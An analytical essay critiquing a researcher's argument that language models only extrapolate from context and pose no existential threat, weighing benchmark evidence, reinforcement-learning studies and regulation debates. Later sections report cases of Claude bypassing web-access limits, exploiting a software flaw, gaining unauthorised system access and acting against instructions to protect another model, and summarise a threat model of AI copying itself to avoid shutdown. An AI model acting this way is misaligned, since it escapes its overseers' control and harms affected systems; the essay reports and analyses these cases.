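Tayyar Madabushi and his two co-authors also use the account to explain why models fall short of advanced reasoning: in-context learning, they say, remains tied to the training data. If B followed A earlier in a string of random tokens, a model will tend to produce B when A appears again. This looks like a simple algorithm, but Niu and colleagues (2025), including Tayyar Madabushi, found that models do it less well with tokens that were rare in training. The three also argue that whoever writes the examples does the difficult part. The person who wrote the sums chose the rule, and the model only had to recognise and continue it.

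### The line between Understand and Apply

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial use a scale from education to describe what language models lack. The scale, David Krathwohl's 2002 revision of Bloom's taxonomy, ranks mental processes from lowest to highest as Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyse, Evaluate and Create. They place language models at Understand.

A student who understands verbs can explain what a verb is, give examples and recognise familiar ones. A linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language has reached the Apply level, because nobody has told her which words belong together. Each level depends on those below it, so a system that can't Apply can't Evaluate or Create either, in the taxonomy's special senses of these words.

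Krathwohl defines Apply as "carrying out or using a procedure in a given situation". A model that infers *a* + *b* + 1 from two sums and applies it to a third seems to do that. The researchers exclude such cases by adding that the problem must be new and that nobody may supply the generalisation. But the prompt never states the rule, and a person who worked it out would normally get credit for finding it.

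They also hold that a test can show Apply only if neither memory nor context-directed extrapolation could explain success. Ruling out memory is ordinary good practice, but extrapolation is much harder to rule out. They offer no way to calculate in advance how far it can reach, so they can attribute any success to it afterwards.

### How the evidence has aged

The first version of the position paper, from 2025, relied heavily on failures by older models. One was on the faux-pas test, in which children try to spot a social blunder, such as telling a host who has made apple pie that you dislike it. Children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82, while the best models, two versions of Flan-T5, scored 0.40.

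Another example came from Blocksworld, where the solver must work out how to rearrange a set of coloured blocks. People with no special training solved 78% of the puzzles, while GPT-4 at its best solved about 36%. When researchers replaced the usual terms with unrelated words but kept the structure the same, GPT-4's score fell to zero without examples and 2% with one. Models also did worse on counterfactual tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9, than on the usual versions, though still better than chance.

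Later models have done much better on two of these tests. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found that GPT-4 failed faux-pas questions mainly because it tended not to commit to an answer, and that it did very well when asked which explanation was more likely. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that o1-preview solved about 98% of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles and 53% of the renamed ones. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5 solved about as many competition planning problems as LAMA, a respected specialised planner. Disguising the names still lowered the models' scores, but less than in earlier studies.

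The first version asserted that the weaknesses persisted in reasoning models such as o1. The gap between 98% and 53% partly supports this, but the rise from zero to 53% counts against the stronger conclusion that models can't carry a plan over to unfamiliar terms.

The current version, dated October 2026, drops Blocksworld and the first version's framing around existential threats, and limits its claims to text-only models. These changes are sensible, but this version still cites the faux-pas and counterfactual studies and still places models at Understand.

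### Reasoning models and new mathematics

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems in mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* treats this training as a more effective way to guide the same extrapolation. In support, it cites findings that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer, and that even incorrect reasoning steps can improve performance.

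Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) supplied stronger evidence for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had many. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

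1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training methods make good answers more likely without extending the range of problems a model can solve.

Other researchers dispute this. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. It outperformed its base model even when both had many attempts, and solved some problems the base model never solved. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that base models given many attempts often reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only solutions with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage.

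Even if Yue and colleagues are right, greater reliability can make a large practical difference. Training that adds no new kind of step could still make long proofs feasible. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and the model can't correct its mistakes. At 80% reliability per step, it would complete the proof about twice in ten billion attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

AI systems have since produced such proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI covered it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous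 problem*. Days later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier described it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

The University of Bath's press release on the 2024 paper included a prediction that language models were unlikely to gain complex reasoning abilities. That prediction has turned out to be wrong about the models' performance.

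Context-directed extrapolation might still describe how the models work. They had an enormous mathematical literature to draw on, and Alpöge guided Claude's approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). But no model could have memorised these proofs. For matrix multiplication, many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so expert opinion in the training text would have pointed to the wrong answer. Human mathematicians also build on known methods, and nobody concludes from this that they can't apply what they know.

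Models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 such questions for *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86%. This unevenness fits Tayyar Madabushi's account, but it fits equally well with the view that models do reason, but unreliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam is also weak evidence about his account, which is now limited to text.

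The account makes testable predictions, and the current version of the position paper names a finding that would refute it. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial expect the same ability to appear where training data provide strong priors and to weaken where they are sparse. The results on rare tokens, renamed planning problems and look-alike constructions mostly support this. But a drop on unfamiliar material doesn't show where a model's abilities end, and people also do somewhat worse on such material. The claim that models stop at Understand did set a limit, and the 2026 proofs exceed it on any ordinary reading of Apply. For extrapolation to rule out an ability in advance, researchers would need to measure a problem's distance from the training data before a model attempts it, and then show that models stop succeeding at some distance.

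## From the experiments to "no existential threat"

Tayyar Madabushi bases his public conclusion about risk on the 2024 experiments. He and his colleagues have stated this conclusion in several versions, some much stronger than others.

### How strong the claim is

The 2023 preprint made one of the strongest claims. *Linkpost*, a summary of it by a user of the online forum LessWrong, quoted the researchers as calling their results "indicative of the complete lack of latent hazardous abilities in LLMs". Latent hazardous abilities are dangerous skills, such as reasoning and planning, that might appear unpredictably as models grow. Tests on 22 tasks can't establish that models completely lack them.

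The published paper is more careful. Lu and colleagues write that they "do not contend that future AI systems could never pose an existential threat" and claim only that the evidence from language models doesn't support the concern. They also call for continued vigilance in AI safety research. Even so, they list "affirming their safety" among the paper's contributions.

The University of Bath's press release (2024) dropped most of this caution. It described language models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and reported that developers could keep deploying them "without safety concerns", although people could still misuse them. Iryna Gurevych, the Darmstadt professor who led the team, qualified this near the end: "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Her university gave that remark more prominence. TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024) said in its headline that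 independent, complex thinking was "not (yet) possible after all", and its text described a lack of evidence rather than safety.

Tayyar Madabushi addressed policymakers in a University of Bath blog post, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*. He wrote that a completely different technology might pose such a threat one day, but that "there is currently no indication that this is likely or even possible". That goes further than the published paper, which left the question of future systems open.

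Some journalists widened the claim from language models to AI in general. GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* reported a finding that AI "doesn't actually pose an existential risk to humans". The Engineer's *New study says AI poses no existential threat to humanity* did the same in its headline, and said the study had demonstrated that no reasoning takes place in language models.

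According to Lu and colleagues' project page, the British government also cited the work in a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. That paper, *Frontier AI*, does not endorse the work. It notes that researchers disagree about how to interpret sudden jumps in ability, but concludes that nobody can reliably predict which new capabilities a larger model will gain.

### The argument in four steps

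Tayyar Madabushi hasn't set out the argument as a list, but his papers and public statements supply each step:

1. An existential threat from language models would come from hazardous abilities that appear unpredictably.
2. Tests without in-context learning found no such abilities.
3. Abilities that rest on in-context learning are predictable and need explicit instructions, so users control them.
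4. The same is true of larger models.

He concludes that language models pose no existential threat, and that regulation on that ground would be premature.

### Danger without surprise

Lu and colleagues cite *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), for the idea that emergent abilities could threaten humanity. Those researchers do worry about unforeseen abilities and want better tests to catch them early, but most of their argument concerns abilities that companies are building on purpose.

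Bengio and colleagues point out that developers are working on systems that plan, act in the world and pursue goals. A malicious user could give such a system a harmful goal. Well-meaning developers could also do so by accident, because nobody knows how to align AI reliably with complex values. The system might then gain people's trust, acquire money or copy itself to other servers so that nobody could shut it down. Companies and armies might also give up control voluntarily, even if the system didn't seek it, because those that keep paying people to check AI decisions may lose out to rivals that don't.

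A company could predict an ability, train a model to have it and advertise it, and the ability would be just as dangerous as one nobody expected. Developers already train models to reason, and Berti and colleagues warn that deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) have accompanied greater autonomy.

Tayyar Madabushi treats dangers that people create or direct as a separate problem from abilities that arise by themselves. This boundary is sensible for research on emergence but too narrow to support the conclusion that language models pose no existential threat, because that conclusion covers every route to catastrophe.

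He accepts that misuse is a real danger, but his examples are fake news, fraud and scam emails. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the more serious possibility that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. It cites a study in which researchers repurposed a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. That system wasn't a language model, but the paper also cites work suggesting that language models could give step-by-step instructions for making bioweapons.

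This is a difficulty for Lu and colleagues, who set aside information retrieval because they say it can't pose an existential threat. A would-be poisoner wants a model that retrieves expert knowledge, explains it clearly and follows instructions. Tests for emergent reasoning don't help to determine whether such an attack could end humanity, which is a separate question.

### What the tests could rule out

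Even if one accepts Lu and colleagues' judgement that no functional ability emerged in GPT-3 without examples, the result leaves a lot open. They classed 19 of their 22 tasks as functional. Suppose those 19 were a random sample of all functional abilities, and that a fraction *q* of such abilities were emergent. The chance of finding none would be

(1 − *q*)^19.

That chance stays above 5% until *q* reaches about 0.15, so finding none would be compatible with roughly one functional ability in seven being emergent.

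Earlier researchers had called most of these tasks emergent, so failing to find emergence in them supports Lu and colleagues' case more than failing to find it in randomly chosen tasks would. But the tasks were short questions with short answers, and none required a model to pursue a goal over many steps or break into a computer.

A bigger problem is that the experiment removed the conditions under which people use these models. Developers tune them to follow instructions, and users give them examples and tools. The safety question is what a model can do with all that help. Tayyar Madabushi answers that the help comes from people, who therefore stay in charge, and the argument depends mostly on that claim.

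### Needing instructions and obeying them

Lu and colleagues argue that because in-context learning is visible in smaller models and strengthens with size, it is predictable and therefore no threat. But a predictable trend can still have unpredictable consequences. The 2025 version of *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* attributes sudden gains to in-context learning becoming more powerful until it reaches a critical point, where the model can solve a particular task. The paper gives no way to work out where that point lies for a dangerous task, so a developer could know that the next model will be better at in-context learning and still not know what it will be able to do.

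One reader of the LessWrong summary thought the finding, if true, made the situation more worrying. If in-context learning explains most of the impressive abilities, the reader argued, anyone with the right prompt can use them, and existing models probably have others that nobody has found. People would gain better control over AI systems, but so would AI systems that prompt themselves and one another.

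Tayyar Madabushi replied that the paper was about the existential threat from latent hazardous abilities. He thought the results gave no reason to expect models to plan or reason independently of what their prompts explicitly required, whatever new tasks they turned out to solve. The reader agreed that models wouldn't start acting by themselves and pointed out that they compute nothing until someone prompts them.

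That doesn't address the reader's point about AI systems prompting each other. The UK government's paper describes programs called scaffolds, which prompt a model to plan how to reach a broad goal and then to carry out each step with tools such as a web browser. The person supplies the goal, and the model and the scaffold generate most of the later instructions. In 2023 such agents often got stuck in loops, but companies now use them for real work, so "the user decides" describes much less of what happens than it did when a user typed a question and read the answer.

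In his policy post, Tayyar Madabushi argues that models' dependence on examples implies a lack of autonomy, because they need explicit, clear instructions for all but the most obvious tasks. But a system that needs an instruction to start may still not keep to it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples involving Claude, the company's model. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-access tool.

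Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department about a homicide: "I may have information regarding this case." Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

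These cases support part of Tayyar Madabushi's view. People had set Claude to work, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it had a secret project of its own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a more serious case earlier in the year, to which human error also contributed. A misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests.

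Still, people had not chosen the methods, some of which got round limits meant to prevent them. Bengio and colleagues warned of this kind of control failure, in which AI systems might adopt undesirable strategies as a means to an end. The October cases are strong evidence against describing language models as inherently controllable. They do little to show any existential danger, because Anthropic considers their real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier security incidents.

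Tayyar Madabushi could reply that his 2025 position paper expressly excludes agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions towards a goal. The exclusion is significant because Bengio and colleagues worry most about agents. Neither the Bath release nor the policy post mentions it.

He also argues that when models deceive people in studies, the intent comes from the researchers' prompts. On LessWrong he attributed one such case, a report that a GPT model had strategically deceived its users under pressure, to careful prompt engineering. This is a reasonable worry about artificial scenarios, because a model given a story with a motive, an opportunity and a victim may continue it the way such stories usually end.

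Anthropic's alignment researchers have reported cases that fit this explanation less well. In simulated scenarios, models acted against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or steer a human coworker. The researchers wrote the scenarios, which may have suggested the motives. But if a background cue can outweigh an explicit instruction, the user isn't really in control. The October cases are even harder to explain this way, because they involved real websites and Anthropic was not trying to produce them.

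### Extending the result to larger models

Lu and colleagues extend their conclusion beyond GPT-3 and its tuned versions to "any model which exhibits a propensity for hallucination or requires prompt engineering", whatever its size. Hallucination means producing fluent falsehoods, and prompt engineering means wording prompts carefully.

The rule assumes that a system capable of reasoning would have neither fault, but people can reason and have both. The models of 2026 provide a better test. The best of them still get some easy questions wrong, so the rule would seem to apply to them. But AI systems produced new mathematical proofs that year, so anyone who had used the rule to forecast what such systems could do would have been badly wrong.

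The rule may still be true if it claims only that current models work by extrapolating from their training data, however impressive the results. But that provides little reassurance, because a working plan for a cyberattack is just as dangerous if a model produced it by extrapolation.

Tayyar Madabushi's best defence is that the prediction was about size. On their project page, Lu and colleagues write that "merely continuing to increase model size" is unlikely to produce emergent reasoning. Today's reasoning models also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't refute that statement. But a forecast about safety has to cover the training methods developers will use, and developers never committed to relying on size alone.

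### Regulation and the claim of diversion

Tayyar Madabushi told the University of Bath that it would be "premature to enact regulations based on perceived existential threats". This doesn't necessarily follow, even if no such threat exists today. Bengio and colleagues propose that companies make if-then commitments, stating in advance which safety measures they will take if a model has a specified dangerous ability. If Tayyar Madabushi is right, no model will have the ability and the measures will never take effect. His objection is stronger against their other proposals, to register advanced systems and give regulators access before release, because these would impose burdens whether or not the danger is real.

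He also said in the Bath release that the "prevailing narrative" of an AI threat prevents the widespread adoption and development of AI and diverts attention from genuine problems. Neither the release nor the policy post offers evidence for this. The claim about development is hard to believe, because funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, according to figures that Swoboda and colleagues cite.

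The part about attention is more plausible, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

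The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people generally considered more likely than existential ones. The one sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it didn't appear in the third and largest experiment.

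This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure how ministers and officials spend their limited time.

Swoboda and colleagues looked at policy more directly and judged the distraction argument largely unsupported. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one focused on catastrophic risk from the largest models. In his policy post, Tayyar Madabushi lists "the enactment of California's AI safety law" among the results of fears of existential risk. If he meant the vetoed bill, his example supports the opposite conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it still receive funding.

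Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party. It does concede some real trade-offs. For example, removing bias and toxic language from training data might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but do little about existential risk.

The trade-off looks small for misinformation, which Tayyar Madabushi considers the most pressing danger. In his post, he suggests that social media platforms should reduce the visibility of posts without verified sources, and that the public should learn not to mistake fluent writing for authority. A government could pursue both policies and still require developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities.
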